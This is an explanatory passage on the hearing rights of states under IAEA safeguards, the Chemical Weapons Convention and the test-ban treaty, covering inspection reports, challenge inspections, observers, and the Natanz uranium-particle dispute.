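Under paragraph 19 of the model agreement, if the Board finds that the IAEA cannot verify non-diversion, it must give the state "every reasonable opportunity" to reassure it before it acts. The paragraph sets no deadline and does not say whether the reassurance should be written or oral. It also tells the Board to consider how much assurance the existing safeguards provide, which can help a state whose explanation is weak. If cameras covered the door of the invented store the whole time the seal was broken, and recorded only plumbers entering, the Board would not have to rely on the plant manager's word alone.

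Nearby paragraphs give the state other ways to make its case. Under paragraph 20, either side can demand consultations about how to interpret or apply the agreement. Under paragraph 21, the state can ask the Board to consider any such question, and the Board must then invite it to take part in the discussion. On its face, this would let a government without a seat on the Board argue its case there before the Director General has reported anything.

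Paragraph 22 provides for arbitration if negotiation fails. The state and the IAEA each choose one arbitrator, and those two elect a third as chair. If one side has not named its arbitrator within 30 days, either side can ask the President of the International Court of Justice to appoint one. Decisions need two votes out of three and bind both parties. A dispute over whether inspectors may see the scale in the workshop could go to such a tribunal. Neither the Board's finding under paragraph 19 nor any action the Board takes as a result can be arbitrated.

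Arbitration could take a long time, so paragraph 18 stops a state from using it to keep inspectors out. If the Board decides that an action by the state is essential and urgent to verify that nobody has diverted material, it can call on the state to take it without delay, even if a dispute procedure is already under way. The state can still argue in arbitration that the demand was wrong, because paragraph 22 does not exclude such disputes, although it does exclude findings under paragraph 19. But the state must meet the demand while the arbitrators deliberate.

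Specialists disagree about whether the Board can choose not to report a state that has broken the rules but answered well. Under paragraph 19, the Board "may" report the matter to the Security Council and the other bodies named in the Statute. Heinonen, writing for UNIDIR, takes this to give the Board discretion over reporting. Carlson argues that the negotiators used "may" to confirm the Board's power to act on strong suspicion, without proof of diversion. On his reading, the Board has to report any non-compliance it finds.

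If Carlson is right, a state must persuade the Board before it makes a finding, because a later apology or promise of reform cannot stop the report, whereas Heinonen's view means that a good answer can still help after the finding. The Board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 but did not report the case to the Security Council until 2006. This timing fits Heinonen's view somewhat better, but it does not prove what the negotiators intended in 1971.

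### Can silence count against the state?

The Board must give the state a chance to reassure it, but if the state wastes that chance, the failure may itself become a ground for action. Paragraph 19 does not say this. Carlson relies on the 1984 history by American negotiators, and acknowledges that the official records they drew on are unavailable and seem to have been incomplete. However, participants and experts from other countries reviewed the history before it was final. It is good evidence of how the American delegation understood the clause, but weaker evidence that every government agreed.

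The argument is sound up to a point. If half a kilogram of plutonium is missing and the state offers no explanation, the IAEA still cannot verify that nobody diverted it, and the state has passed up the easiest way to change that. The Board does not have to wait indefinitely for a reply.

Silence is much weaker evidence that somebody diverted the plutonium. An innocent government may have lost the records, may be protecting a military secret unrelated to nuclear weapons, or may think the question exceeds the IAEA's powers. An unanswered letter alone would seldom meet Carlson's own standard, that diversion must be more likely than not. His presumption against a state that has failed to declare material is easier to defend, because the Board then has evidence of an established failure as well as the state's silence.

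Failing to explain also differs from refusing to let inspectors in. Carlson treats refusal of a special inspection, or of an urgent demand from the Board, as a fundamental violation, so the Board need not decide whether anyone diverted nuclear material. He accepts that a major safety problem might justify closing a site for a limited time, in which case the model agreement requires the state and the IAEA to arrange promptly for the agency to do its work in some other way. No state had invoked that provision by 2022. The Board found North Korea in non-compliance only after the country had refused inspectors access, so its case, though often the first example given of a state that wasted its chances to explain, is weak evidence of what silence alone would justify.

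Romania made the fullest use of its opportunity. According to Heinonen's UNIDIR study, in May 1992 it voluntarily reported undeclared laboratory work from 1985 and asked the IAEA to verify the account through a special inspection. The Board still had the matter reported to the Security Council, but because Romania had cooperated fully, the report was only for information. Disclosure was easier for Romania's new government because the work had been done under the regime it had replaced.

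The weight the Board gives a state's silence should also depend on what the IAEA has told the state. In the case of the underweight can, the government knows the date of the inspection, the amount missing and the margin of error, and its own staff can weigh the can again. If it says nothing, the Board can reasonably hold that against it. A government that has received only a general question about a building, prompted by intelligence it has not seen, may not know what would count as an answer. The Board would have to ask whether such a state had been given "every reasonable opportunity" before treating its silence as a ground for action.

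## Chemical inspections: who has the last word on the report

It is unclear whether a government sees the IAEA's draft report before the Board does. The Chemical Weapons Convention is more explicit. After a routine inspection, the OPCW gives the government its findings in writing twice and must attach the government's comments to the second document. Attaching comments does not change the text itself, however, and how much a government can influence the wording depends on the kind of inspection.

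The OPCW (2025) counted 229 inspections in 2024, 200 of them at chemical industry sites. The convention lists the most worrying chemicals in three schedules. Schedule 1 contains those with the fewest peaceful uses, while industry uses the chemicals in Schedules 2 and 3 more widely. Inspectors also visit plants that make other chemicals in bulk. At each site, they compare what they find with the government's declaration.

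Suppose an American ink factory uses thiodiglycol, a Schedule 2 chemical that can also be used to make mustard gas. The factory declared that it used 40 tonnes last year, but its stock records suggest 43. Both figures are well above 10 tonnes a year, the threshold at which a site with this class of chemical becomes open to inspection, according to India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention.

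### Answering on site

Part II of the convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* (the Verification Annex) sets out the general rules for inspections. At the airport, the inspected state's officials may check the inspectors' equipment and exclude anything that does not match the approved description. At the plant, the state's representatives may watch everything the team does, sit in on interviews with employees, and object to questions they consider irrelevant. If the team leader insists that a question is relevant, the state receives it in writing for reply. The team can record any refusal to answer, and the reasons given, in the part of its report on cooperation.

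The inspected state or plant produces much of the evidence. Its representatives take photographs at the inspectors' request, and the state and the inspectors each keep a copy. The inspectors decide whether a photograph shows what they asked for. Plant or government staff normally take any samples while the inspectors watch. The state may keep part of each sample or take a duplicate, and may be present when the team analyses samples on site. If the team sends samples elsewhere, at least two laboratories must analyse them.

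These safeguards seldom matter in industry, because inspectors seldom take samples there. They took samples in 11 of 241 industry inspections in 2016 (OPCW, *Summary of Verification Activities in 2016*, 2017) and in 10 of 241 in 2017 (OPCW, *Summary of Verification Activities in 2017*, 2018). The pandemic later reduced the number further, though the OPCW expected to resume routine sampling in 2023. A disagreement at an ordinary plant is therefore more likely to concern its stock records than a laboratory result.

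When something is unclear, the inspectors must promptly ask the state's representative, who must clarify it before the inspection ends. If the question concerns a building or an object, the inspectors can ask for a photograph of it. If the matter is still unclear, they notify the secretariat immediately and include the open question in their report, with the state's explanation and any photographs.

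At the ink factory, the manager might say that a customer returned three tonnes and a clerk entered them as a new delivery. If the returns note supports this, the discrepancy is resolved. If nobody can find the note before the inspectors leave, both the discrepancy and the manager's explanation go into the report.

The government's escorts may have mixed loyalties. In India, NACWC also expects them to protect the plant's confidential information and interests. The note that explains the missing three tonnes might also show what the customer paid. An escort could cover the price and show the inspectors the rest, but a cautious one might prefer to leave the discrepancy unexplained.

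### A signature that concedes nothing

The team goes over its preliminary findings with government and plant representatives in a meeting that must finish within 24 hours of the end of the inspection. It hands over the findings in writing, with a list of samples and copies of any documents it intends to take away. The head of the team signs the findings, and the state's representative countersigns them.

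The countersignature shows only that the representative has taken note of the contents. The OPCW's *Revised Templates for Preliminary Findings and Final Inspection Reports* (2016) prints "Notice taken" above the signature line. A representative can therefore sign and still dispute every figure. Under the annex, the representative "shall" countersign, so refusing to sign is not a proper form of protest. It is better to object in the form's own annex for the state's comments, which the OPCW included in the forms for both preliminary findings and the final report.

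Each page of the form for Schedule 1 sites also has space for the initials of the team leader and the state's representative, and the team prints two copies. This gives the state a reliable record to compare with the final report. In India, the national authority keeps a signed copy, and the plant also receives one.

An inspected state may not see in writing how serious its unresolved issues are until after the inspectors have gone home. Under the 2016 form for preliminary findings, the inspectors list everything unresolved as "pending issues", whether it is a discrepancy, an ambiguity, an inspection aim the team could not meet, or simply a declaration that the government needs to amend. The team leader may give an opinion of how serious these issues are, but only orally. When the secretariat later prepares the final report, it can classify an unresolved matter as an "issue requiring further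 attention" or as an "uncertainty".

### Ten days to write and twenty to answer

The inspectors have 10 days after the inspection to prepare their final report. Paragraph 62 of the treaty text that the OPCW publishes limits the report to facts relevant to compliance and also requires an account of how the state cooperated. Inspectors who disagree with their colleagues can have their own observations attached. The state receives the report immediately, and the secretariat annexes any written comments that the state "may immediately make". The report and comments must reach the Director-General within 30 days of the inspection.

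The report is already called final when the state first reads it. Paragraph 63 has no procedure for revising it, but does not forbid the inspectors from correcting an obvious error. If the ink factory finds the missing returns note, the sure way to get it to the Director-General is to include it in the government's comments.

The OPCW deals with governments, so a company's objections must go through a national authority. In Britain, this is an office within DESNZ, the energy department. In the United States, the Commerce Department handles industrial inspections and gives a plant at least seven working days to send comments on the final report. The table shows how this would fit into the 30 days if an inspection ended on a Monday and everyone used all the time available.

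| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| Monday, day 0 | The inspection ends |
| Tuesday, day 1 | The debriefing ends, with both signatures on the preliminary findings |
| Thursday, day 10 | The inspectors finish the final report, and it reaches the plant the same day |
| Monday, day 21 | The plant's seven working days run out |
| Wednesday, day 30 | The report and the government's comments must reach the Director-General |

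Officials in Washington would have seven working days, from day 22 to day 30, to check the plant's comments, write the government's reply and get it to The Hague. If the report reached the plant on the following Monday, day 14, the plant's deadline would move to day 23 and the officials would have only five working days. The schedule is workable, but a public holiday or a slow courier would use up much of the spare time.

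The convention does not give the state a right to the full period of up to 20 days between the report and the final deadline. It provides only for comments made "immediately", so a government that takes two weeks is relying on the inspectors' patience. Outside laboratories could shorten the time further. The secretariat has to include their results in the final report, and 10 days is not long to ship samples to two laboratories and wait for both to finish.

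The right to comment also belongs to the government alone, and paragraph 63 does not require it to pass on what the plant has written. If the ink factory's manager blames the error on confusing instructions from the Commerce Department, that explanation may well not reach The Hague.

### When a clarification is not enough

Under paragraph 64, the Director-General must ask the state for clarification if the report contains uncertainties, or if the state's cooperation fell short of the required standard. Under paragraph 65, the Director-General must inform the Executive Council "without delay" if the uncertainties cannot be removed, or if the facts suggest that the state has not met its obligations.

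The second ground does not require another round of questions. If inspectors found a working nerve-agent laboratory behind the ink factory, the Director-General would not first have to ask the government to explain it, because the government would already have had the chance to respond during the inspection and in its comments on the report. This partly meets Goldschmidt's demand for speed. A state whose ledger is merely puzzling would still get the further hearing that supporters of prior consultation want.

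However, paragraph 64 sets no deadline for the clarification, and the Director-General has to judge when an uncertainty "cannot be removed". A Director-General who expects one more letter to settle the matter can keep writing to the state. This is the same sort of latitude that Findlay defends at the IAEA, and it carries the same risk that a state will use it to delay.

The labels in the report affect this process. The convention uses the word "uncertainties" in paragraph 64, but "issues requiring further attention" does not appear in Part II's rules on reports. On a strict reading, an uncertainty obliges the Director-General to approach the state, but a lesser issue does so only if the state also failed to cooperate. The secretariat presumably follows up the lesser issues anyway. The ink company may still have more to lose from the label than from the figure of 43 tonnes, and it can contest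 the label in writing only through the government's comments on the final report.

Issues of the lesser kind are fairly uncommon. Excluding operations in Syria, the OPCW registered one or more in 21 of 305 inspections in 2016 (about 7 per cent) and in 24 of 321 in 2017 (7.5 per cent). Industry inspections accounted for 19 of the 21 in 2016 and 23 of the 24 in 2017. Over the two years, about one industry inspection in eleven or twelve had issues, compared with three of 144 inspections at sites connected with chemical weapons. Part of the reason may be that inspectors were continuously present at plants that were destroying weapons and could settle questions as they arose.

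If issues arose at the same rate in 2024, about 17 of that year's 200 industry inspections would have produced at least one issue. Most issues were probably minor, since the OPCW met its inspection aims at every inspection in 2016 and 2017. The count may exclude problems that a plant resolved before the inspectors left.

### Three rules for changing the text

A routine report contains facts and goes to the Director-General in confidence, so a state has limited reason to fight over its wording. It has more reason to do so in a challenge inspection, because the report goes to the accuser and to the other member states. Part X of the Verification Annex therefore entitles the inspected state to see a draft. Under paragraph 61, the state may identify confidential information unrelated to chemical weapons that it thinks should stay inside the secretariat. The secretariat must also consider the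 state's proposals for changes and, "using its own discretion, wherever possible, adopt them".

Article IV of the test-ban treaty combines the two approaches for its on-site inspections. The inspected state has 48 hours to comment on a draft, offer explanations and identify information that it considers unrelated to the purpose of the inspection. The Director-General must incorporate the state's proposed changes wherever possible and annex its comments and explanations to the report.

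| | Routine chemical inspection | Chemical challenge inspection | Test-ban on-site inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the state receives | A final report, prepared within 10 days | A draft, within 20 days | A draft |
| Time to respond | No set period, but the report is due by day 30 | No set period, but the report is due by day 30 | 48 hours |
| Changes to the text | No procedure | Wherever possible, at the secretariat's discretion | Wherever possible |
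| Comments annexed | Yes | Paragraph 61 does not mention it | Yes |
| Who receives the report | The Director-General | The requesting state, the Executive Council and all members | The requesting state, the Executive Council and all members |

Letting the inspected state correct a draft is better for accuracy than letting it add an annex. If inspectors write that a building has two exits when it has three, the secretariat can change the number. Under the routine rule, the wrong number can stay in the body of the report while the right one appears at the back, and the reader has to decide whom to believe. An annex works better for a real disagreement, such as whether a returns note is genuine, because each side can make its case without agreeing on the wording.

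A government can check the number of exits in two days, but it would struggle to contest a scientific finding in that time. Test-ban inspections can last up to 60 days, or 130 with an extension, so a government could have 48 hours to answer a report on four months of fieldwork. Its scientists will have followed much of that work, which helps, but they could not repeat a difficult radioactivity measurement in 48 hours. The roughly 10 days allowed after a challenge inspection are more realistic.

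Routine reports are the easiest to keep secret because few people receive them. The convention's confidentiality rules require the secretariat, if necessary, to put information into less sensitive forms before sending a report to anyone other than the inspected state. In its report on 2024, the OPCW still did not name one country that had declared chemical weapons, calling it "a State Party" because the country had asked for its name to be highly protected.

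Secrets need more protection in a report that many governments will read. Detailed information from a challenge inspection goes into an appendix that stays inside the secretariat, and the inspected state can ask for further cuts to the draft. Annexing the state's comments to the report is less useful when secrets are involved. Under the test-ban rule, those comments go wherever the report goes, so a government that can refute a finding only by describing a secret military project must choose between a vague reply and a damaging disclosure.

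A government that can change a report's text can also weaken it. Governments can't do this to an individual routine report, because they can only add to it. But they did have a say in the 2016 forms, in which the OPCW reduced narrative and used more tables, citing efficiency and consistency. The OPCW later introduced new forms for most industrial sites, which also emphasized concise facts. A table of declared and verified quantities is easy to check, but it leaves an inspector little room to explain, for example, why a manager's account seemed rehearsed.

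Paragraph 61 leaves much more room for pressure. It does not clearly limit a state's proposals to the protection of secrets, so a government could also ask the secretariat to replace "refused" with "was unable to provide". Because "wherever possible" favours the state and "its own discretion" favours the secretariat, a firm Director-General could reject the change, but a weaker one could accept it as a stylistic edit.

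The Executive Council has some protection because it receives a preliminary report much earlier than the final one. The inspection team must submit the preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to headquarters, and the Director-General promptly sends it to the Council and both states. If the preliminary report said "refused" and the final one did not, an attentive delegation could ask why. However, a mistaken finding could circulate for two weeks before the inspected state received a draft of the final report, although the state would by then have seen the team's findings at the debriefing.

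The test-ban rule omits the phrase about discretion, so its presumption in favour of the state's changes is somewhat stronger. Readers can see from its annex what the state said, but not necessarily which of the state's requests the Director-General accepted. None of the three rules requires a list of accepted changes, which would let governments distinguish a corrected date from a softened finding.

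It is also uncertain whether a state can have its comments annexed after a challenge inspection. Under paragraph 66 of Part II, the general rules apply to every kind of inspection except where the specific rules differ. A state could argue that paragraph 61 adds the right to propose changes without removing the right to an annex. The secretariat could answer that paragraph 61 replaces the whole procedure. Either way, the state could still send the Council its own assessment.

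The same question matters more in investigations of alleged chemical attacks, because the section on reports in Part XI does not mention a draft or comments. The Director-General sends the preliminary and final reports promptly to the Council and all members. If paragraph 66 does not extend the right to an annex to these investigations, no written reply from the accused state is attached to the report. No government requested a challenge inspection or an investigation of this kind in 2024. The OPCW's disputed report on the attack in Douma, Syria, came from a special mission outside the Part XI procedure.

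## Challenge inspections: the observer and the inspected state's defences

A routine chemical inspection involves the inspectors and one government, but in a challenge inspection the requesting state may also send an observer to watch the inspectors work. If it does, the inspected state has to explain itself with its accuser's representative nearby. The inspected state has several defences, the first of which is to refuse the observer.

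Suppose a foreign government believes that an undeclared warehouse across the road from the American ink factory hides a nerve-agent laboratory. Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention allows requests for challenge inspections of undeclared places as well as declared ones. Part X of the Convention's Verification Annex contains the detailed rules.

### Who the observer works for

The observer represents the requesting state and may be a national of that state or of a third country. The inspectors work for the OPCW, and none of them may be a national of the requesting or the inspected state.

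In the OPCW's *Notification Formats in Challenge Inspection* (1997), the requesting state names its observer in the request but can leave out the observer's nationality. A second form covers nationality, passport details and languages. The Director-General passes these details on with the notice of the inspection, so the inspected state should know who the observer is before the team arrives.

The inspected state can then refuse the observer. Article IX expects a state to accept the observer "as a rule", but nobody can overrule a refusal. The final report, which goes to every member of the convention, must record the refusal. If American officials rejected the observer because they took him for a spy, the report would have to mention the refusal but not the reason. To put their reason on record, they would have to include it in the assessment that each of the two governments may send to the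 Executive Council.

An observer whom the inspected state accepts may travel to the edge of the site and stay in touch with the requesting state's embassy throughout, using communications that the inspected state must provide. The inspectors have to keep the observer informed about the inspection and their findings. The observer can recommend that they open a particular door or question a particular chemist, but the team decides how much weight to give the advice. The inspected state decides how far into the site the observer may go.

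After the visit, the observer can report only to his or her own government and has no direct say at the OPCW, according to *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002), the proceedings of a workshop of 28 experts.

### The timetable

Suppose notice of the warehouse inspection reaches Washington at 6 a.m. on a Monday, the inspectors arrive as early as the rules allow, and American officials use all the time they have.

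| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Monday, 6 a.m. | The government learns the location of the site, 12 hours before the inspectors arrive |
| Monday, 6 p.m. | The inspectors reach the airport |
| Tuesday, 6 a.m. | The government must start recording vehicles that leave the site |
| Tuesday, 6 p.m. | The government's 24 hours to accept the requested perimeter or propose another run out |
| Wednesday, 6 a.m. | The inspectors reach the perimeter, and up to 72 hours of negotiation begin |
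| Saturday, 6 a.m. | The government must let the inspectors in, 108 hours after they landed |
| Tuesday, 6 p.m. | The 84 hours of inspection end, unless the government agrees to an extension |

The whole process takes eight and a half days. At the ink factory, which the government has declared, the inspectors would have to reach the perimeter within 24 hours of landing and could go in after a briefing of at most three hours, by about 9 p.m. on the first Tuesday. The slower timetable applies to undeclared places, where a secret laboratory is more likely to be.

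As Tucker notes, officials may legitimately need the extra time to find out who owns the site, get a map and put away unrelated secrets. The US Defense Department regarded the 108 hours as an absolute right, but this view was controversial, and Part X calls for access "as soon as possible".

The state may propose a larger perimeter than the requested one, but not a smaller one. In a law student's note, *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, Greengarden imagines Syria offering inspectors a much narrower perimeter. Part X rules this out, because the alternative perimeter must include the whole requested area. If the talks fail, the state's proposed perimeter becomes the final one, but the state must still give access within the requested perimeter. A larger perimeter can still help the state, because it keeps inspectors further from sensitive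 buildings while they wait and gives them more ground to search afterwards.

While they wait at the perimeter, the inspectors may watch the exits, check departing lorries, and take air and soil samples in a band up to 50 metres wide outside it. They may not search people or private cars on the way out, so they would be much more likely to catch someone smuggling out a reactor vessel than a laboratory notebook. During one trial inspection of a commercial plant, dozens of vehicles left at a change of shift, and the inspectors concentrated on tankers and on trucks carrying drums.

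A guilty government with a seat on the Executive Council may also get more than 12 hours' warning, because the request goes to the Council and the government would presumably receive a copy. The workshop therefore advised requesting states to withhold the site's name for as long as possible, which the rules permit.

Even so, the notice is short compared with that for other inspections. Greengarden reports that the OPCW told Syria on 19 January 2017 that it would inspect the Barzah research centre ten days later, under a separate Council decision. Syria asked for a postponement on security grounds, and the inspectors entered on 25 February.

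### Answering from behind a closed door

Under managed access, the two sides negotiate how much the inspectors may see. The state can remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can ask the laboratory to report only whether listed chemicals or their breakdown products are present. In exceptional cases it can admit a single inspector to part of the site. The convention also allows for constitutional rights. If the warehouse's owner refused entry, American officials would need a criminal warrant. They would need three warrants for a site with three unwilling owners.

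A state that restricts access must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that what it has withheld is unrelated to the suspected breach. It might lift one corner of a cover, or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. Article IX makes this effort to demonstrate compliance both a right and an obligation, and a state may not use managed access to hide a violation.

The value of the substitute depends on the details. In the workshop's fictional case, the host government lets inspectors into five of the 15 rooms in a research building, chosen at random. If one room contained the evidence, they would have a one-in-three chance of picking it. If three rooms contained evidence, the chance of picking at least one would rise to about 74 per cent. Either way, an innocent government would have rather weak proof of its innocence. Some experts thought random choice was better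 suited to rows of identical bunkers. Several wanted the team to walk through the whole building with the doors open before choosing five rooms to search.

Sample analysis raises a similar problem. In 2002 the OPCW required software that hid part of the results to protect trade secrets. At its strictest setting, the software reported only whether a Schedule 1 chemical was present, so the analyst could not judge how well the sample matched or even whether the machine was working. It also ignored chemicals outside the convention's lists. A clean result from such a test helps an honest state less than a fuller analysis that its own chemists can watch, the alternative the workshop preferred. Each sample matters because there is time for only about five to seven in the whole inspection.

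Inspectors tend to grow suspicious when a state covers too much, and their report must assess how much access they received. A state with real secrets therefore has a reason to protect only those secrets.

### Stopping an abusive request

Before the inspection starts, the Executive Council has 12 hours to stop it if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the scope of the convention. Stopping it requires the votes of three-quarters of all members, or 31 of 41, so absences and abstentions count in favour of the inspection. Neither the requesting state nor the inspected state takes part in the decision. If both have seats on the Council, the inspection goes ahead if nine of the other 39 members stay away.

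The Council's power to stop an inspection is a weak defence for the inspected state. The state cannot argue its case when the Council decides, and the Council might struggle to meet in time, since many delegates in 2002 were based in Brussels and would have needed instructions from their capitals. If the Council does nothing, the inspection goes ahead. This suits people who fear that a prior hearing gives a guilty state time to remove evidence, as Goldschmidt does in the nuclear field.

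The inspected state has a better opportunity to respond afterwards, when it may take part in the Council's review of the final report. It will already have seen the draft. The Council considers whether there was a breach, whether the request fell within the convention's scope and whether there was abuse. If it finds abuse, it must examine whether the requesting state should bear any of the costs.

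In the workshop's story, a deputy foreign minister demands repayment of all expenses and lost profits, plus punitive damages. Article IX mentions only the "financial implications" of the inspection, which might include a plant's lost production but are unlikely to include a penalty. An inspection that finds nothing also does not prove that the request was abusive. The requesting state needed only a genuine concern and appropriate information to support it, and the experts stressed that a failure to find proof should not count as proof of compliance. An innocent government could therefore answer every question and still not receive an apology or a clear finding that it had complied.

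### A check on the inspectors or the accuser's eyes

An observer sent by the government that requested the inspection can help the inspected state. If the inspectors find nothing, the requesting government may suspect that they were careless or looked in the wrong place. It will find this harder to argue if its own representative watched them open every room. According to Tucker, the observer's first role is to confirm that the team worked fairly and professionally. The second is to make recommendations, which can also keep a hurried team from missing something.

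Observers do not have the inspectors' duty to keep what they learn confidential. They hear about findings as they emerge and can telephone their embassy at once. An observer might report a suspicious residue on Sunday, and the accusing government could announce it to the press before the warehouse manager explains it on Tuesday. The inspected state's right to comment on the written report does little to undo a false alarm that has already been publicised.

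The workshop also expected the observer to give the inspectors confidential intelligence to help them decide where to look. They would need it, because nobody can thoroughly search a complex of fifty buildings in 84 hours. But the inspected state might then be questioned about a particular room without knowing what intelligence had prompted the questions, as can happen in nuclear safeguards. It could answer them, but it could not point out errors in intelligence it had not seen.

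A British mock inspection confirmed the fears of both sides. The person playing the observer was told to collect intelligence and given a list of things to find out. The hosts responded by confining the observer to a small room for the whole inspection. The observer then called a press conference and accused them of concealing essential information. A single exercise with what Tucker calls a "particularly energetic" player can't show how often real observers would spy. But it suggests that a state can damage its public reputation by restraining an observer, even one it has good reason to distrust.

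The case for admitting observers is stronger than the case for refusing them, provided the state uses its control over their access. To check the inspectors, an observer needs to know which buildings they entered, what they asked for and what the hosts refused. The state could let the observer learn this by watching from a corridor and attending the daily meetings, without entering a secret laboratory. Refusing an observer protects more secrets, but the refusal is recorded in the report and gives the accuser an excuse to dismiss a favourable result.

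The rules are weakest on what the observer tells the inspection team. Workshop participants thought the final report should cover the observer's comments and recommendations, though Part X does not list them among the report's contents. They also wanted the report to leave out sensitive intelligence, since observers would otherwise stop sharing it. That is a sensible reason, but leaving it out would deny the inspected state the material it would most want to rebut.

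### Observers under the test-ban treaty

Unlike the chemical convention, the test-ban treaty requires the Executive Council to approve an inspection before it can begin. The inspected state then has 12 hours to refuse the observer, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *On-Site Inspections*, a paragraph-by-paragraph analysis of the treaty's inspection rules. The chemical convention sets no deadline for refusal. States that jointly request a test-ban inspection may send up to three observers between them.

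Observers can contact their embassies, receive the findings and make recommendations, and the inspected state controls their access. Observers have most of the inspectors' diplomatic protections, but not the one for samples and equipment, so they cannot use immunity to take soil samples home.

Two differences give an observer more scope. The inspection area can cover 1,000 square kilometres and the work can last for months, so the observer might see a good deal of the surrounding region. The requesting state may also choose its observer from the treaty's list of inspectors, even though its nationals cannot serve on the inspection team. Such an observer would be well placed both to judge the team's work and to notice things unrelated to nuclear testing.

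The inspected state also has a stronger right to reply. It can supply readings from its own monitoring stations and ask the team to document additional facts. The inspectors must include its data and explanations about the suspicious event in their report, a duty with no equivalent in Part X of the chemical annex. If the government thinks the tremor was a mine collapse, its evidence reaches the Council through the inspectors' report as well as its own comments.

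### What the practice inspections showed

No one has carried out a real challenge inspection, so the evidence on these rights comes from rehearsals. By 2002 Brazil, India, Pakistan, South Africa, Sweden, Switzerland, Britain and the United States had held rehearsals, some with OPCW staff taking part.

The British trials suggested that protecting secrets while giving inspectors access is easier than officials might fear. John Walker of the Foreign Office told the workshop that no building was too sensitive for some form of access, as long as the hosts had prepared carefully. He advised hosts who did not know an answer to find it rather than give a wrong or partial one. Hosts could also be too helpful, since inspectors became suspicious if they felt they were being led.

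Other trials showed how a truthful explanation can fail to reach inspectors. In Brazil, some inspectors spoke Spanish but none spoke Portuguese, and they understood only about 75 per cent of what they heard. At American military sites, the hosts tended to make their opening briefings as uninformative as possible, so they missed their best early chance to explain oddities, such as large containers of chlorine, before an inspector found them.

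Greengarden draws a bleaker lesson from a 2011 OPCW exercise, in which the most likely scenario was an uncooperative host. A guilty state would have reason to obstruct the inspection team, and even an innocent one might be too offended to help. He suggests that the requesting state prepare several possible perimeters in advance to save time.

The rehearsals probably make the procedure look easier than it would be. Those the workshop knew of used teams of about ten, but its fictional chemical complex needed 30 inspectors, who had to arrive on four flights. The host governments had also agreed to take part. A mock inspection can test whether a cover hides a machine, but it does little to recreate the pressure on a government that believes its reputation or secrets are at stake.

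### Why no state has asked for one

No state requested a challenge inspection between 1997, when the convention took effect, and the end of 2021 (Bertha, 2021, *The Verification Regime within and outside the Chemical Weapons Convention*). No request seems to have become public between then and early December 2026.

In the convention's early years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating it but never requested a challenge inspection. One likely reason is that a request must include the information behind the concern. The requesting state need not identify its sources, but a detailed account can still reveal them, and documents sent to the Council tend to leak. The accused state might also retaliate with a request of its own.

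A third worry is that the inspectors will find nothing and the suspected state will claim vindication. Greengarden argues that the United States and its allies should nevertheless have requested an inspection of Barzah in April 2018 instead of bombing it. He proposes a joint request, to spread the risk of retaliation, and points out that the convention sets no limit on further requests if the first inspection fails. He also thinks that governments would not have had to reveal intelligence, because there were many videos of chemical attacks in Syria. This point is less convincing, because a video of an attack does not show what a particular laboratory contains.

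Governments also disagree about whether they must consult a suspected state before requesting a challenge inspection. China, Iran and Russia have said that they must, while the European Union reads Article IX as encouraging consultation without requiring it. In Syria's case, states avoided the problem by creating special investigative bodies outside the convention's procedures.

Bertha argues that the longer states go without a challenge inspection, the less likely they are to request one, because the first will attract more attention and more people will expect it to produce a clear result. The experts in 2002 already thought the first inspection was long overdue and would have liked one or two a year, so that a request would seem less like an accusation. Regular inspections would also have helped innocent states, since an observer is less of a threat at a fairly ordinary inspection than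 at a historic one.

Money is a more recent obstacle. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the OPCW was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid. A large team sent at short notice would compete with other work for the remaining money, though the shortfall cannot explain the decades of disuse. Part X allows a government to ask the Director-General, before submitting a request, whether the secretariat could act on it immediately.

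## Do replies correct the inspectors' errors?

Supporters of hearing the state first believe that inspectors often misread what they find and that the state can correct them. Four public disputes partly test this belief. In each, inspectors drew a conclusion from physical evidence, the accused government disputed it, and someone later checked at least part of the government's claims.

### Uranium particles at Natanz, 2003 to 2005

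Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent U-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment plants raise that share, usually with fast-spinning centrifuges. Most power reactors need uranium with less than 5 per cent U-235, and weapons need about 90 per cent. Uranium with 20 per cent or more counts as highly enriched.

In the spring of 2003, IAEA inspectors took wipe samples at a pilot enrichment plant at Natanz before Iran had fed any uranium into it. The samples should have been clean, but some contained particles of highly enriched uranium. The agency gave the results to Iran's mission in Vienna on 11 June and asked for a prompt explanation, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (26 August 2003). The United States alleged that Iran had made the material itself, according to a later AP article, *Nuclear agency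 tests support Iranian claims*.

Iran answered in August that the particles must have arrived on centrifuge parts bought abroad. Inspectors had good reason to doubt this because other Iranian statements were proving false at the same time. When 1.9 kilograms of uranium gas was found missing from two cylinders, Iranian officials blamed leaking valves and a storeroom that reached 55°C in summer. In October they admitted using the gas to test centrifuges. They had also denied making a particular uranium compound until laboratory analysis found it in their waste.

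The agency's centrifuge experts visited Iran in June and concluded that nobody could have reached the level seen at Natanz from published information and computer simulations alone, without testing centrifuges with uranium gas. On 24 June the agency sent Iran a summary report for comment. In July Iranian officials said they were not ready to discuss the experts' findings. In August they moved the start of the programme back from 1997 to 1985 and acknowledged foreign drawings and parts, but they denied the gas tests until October. The experts had been right, and the comment stage corrected Iran's account rather than theirs. In November, a second IAEA report under the same title (2003) described a "policy of concealment" that had lasted until the previous month.

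Unlike the others, the claim about imported parts was one the agency could test without trusting Iran. If it was true, the imported parts should carry highly enriched particles and the Iranian-made ones should mostly not. Similar particles should also turn up wherever the parts had come from. In October 2003 Iran handed over a list of parts and identified the batches it blamed.

By November 2004 the agency had taken about 300 samples. The IAEA's report of that month, again under the same title (2004), gave evidence on both sides. Iranian-made parts showed mainly low enriched uranium, while imported parts showed both low and highly enriched uranium. Many particles enriched to about 54 per cent were on imported parts and on rotors assembled from them. However, particles enriched to about 36 per cent were concentrated in one room of a Tehran workshop, which Iran had renovated before it let inspectors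 take samples there. Information from the main supplier country also suggested that not all the highly enriched particles had come from that country. The agency concluded that the data tended "on balance" to support Iran's account of much of the contamination, but it still listed secret enrichment as a possible explanation.

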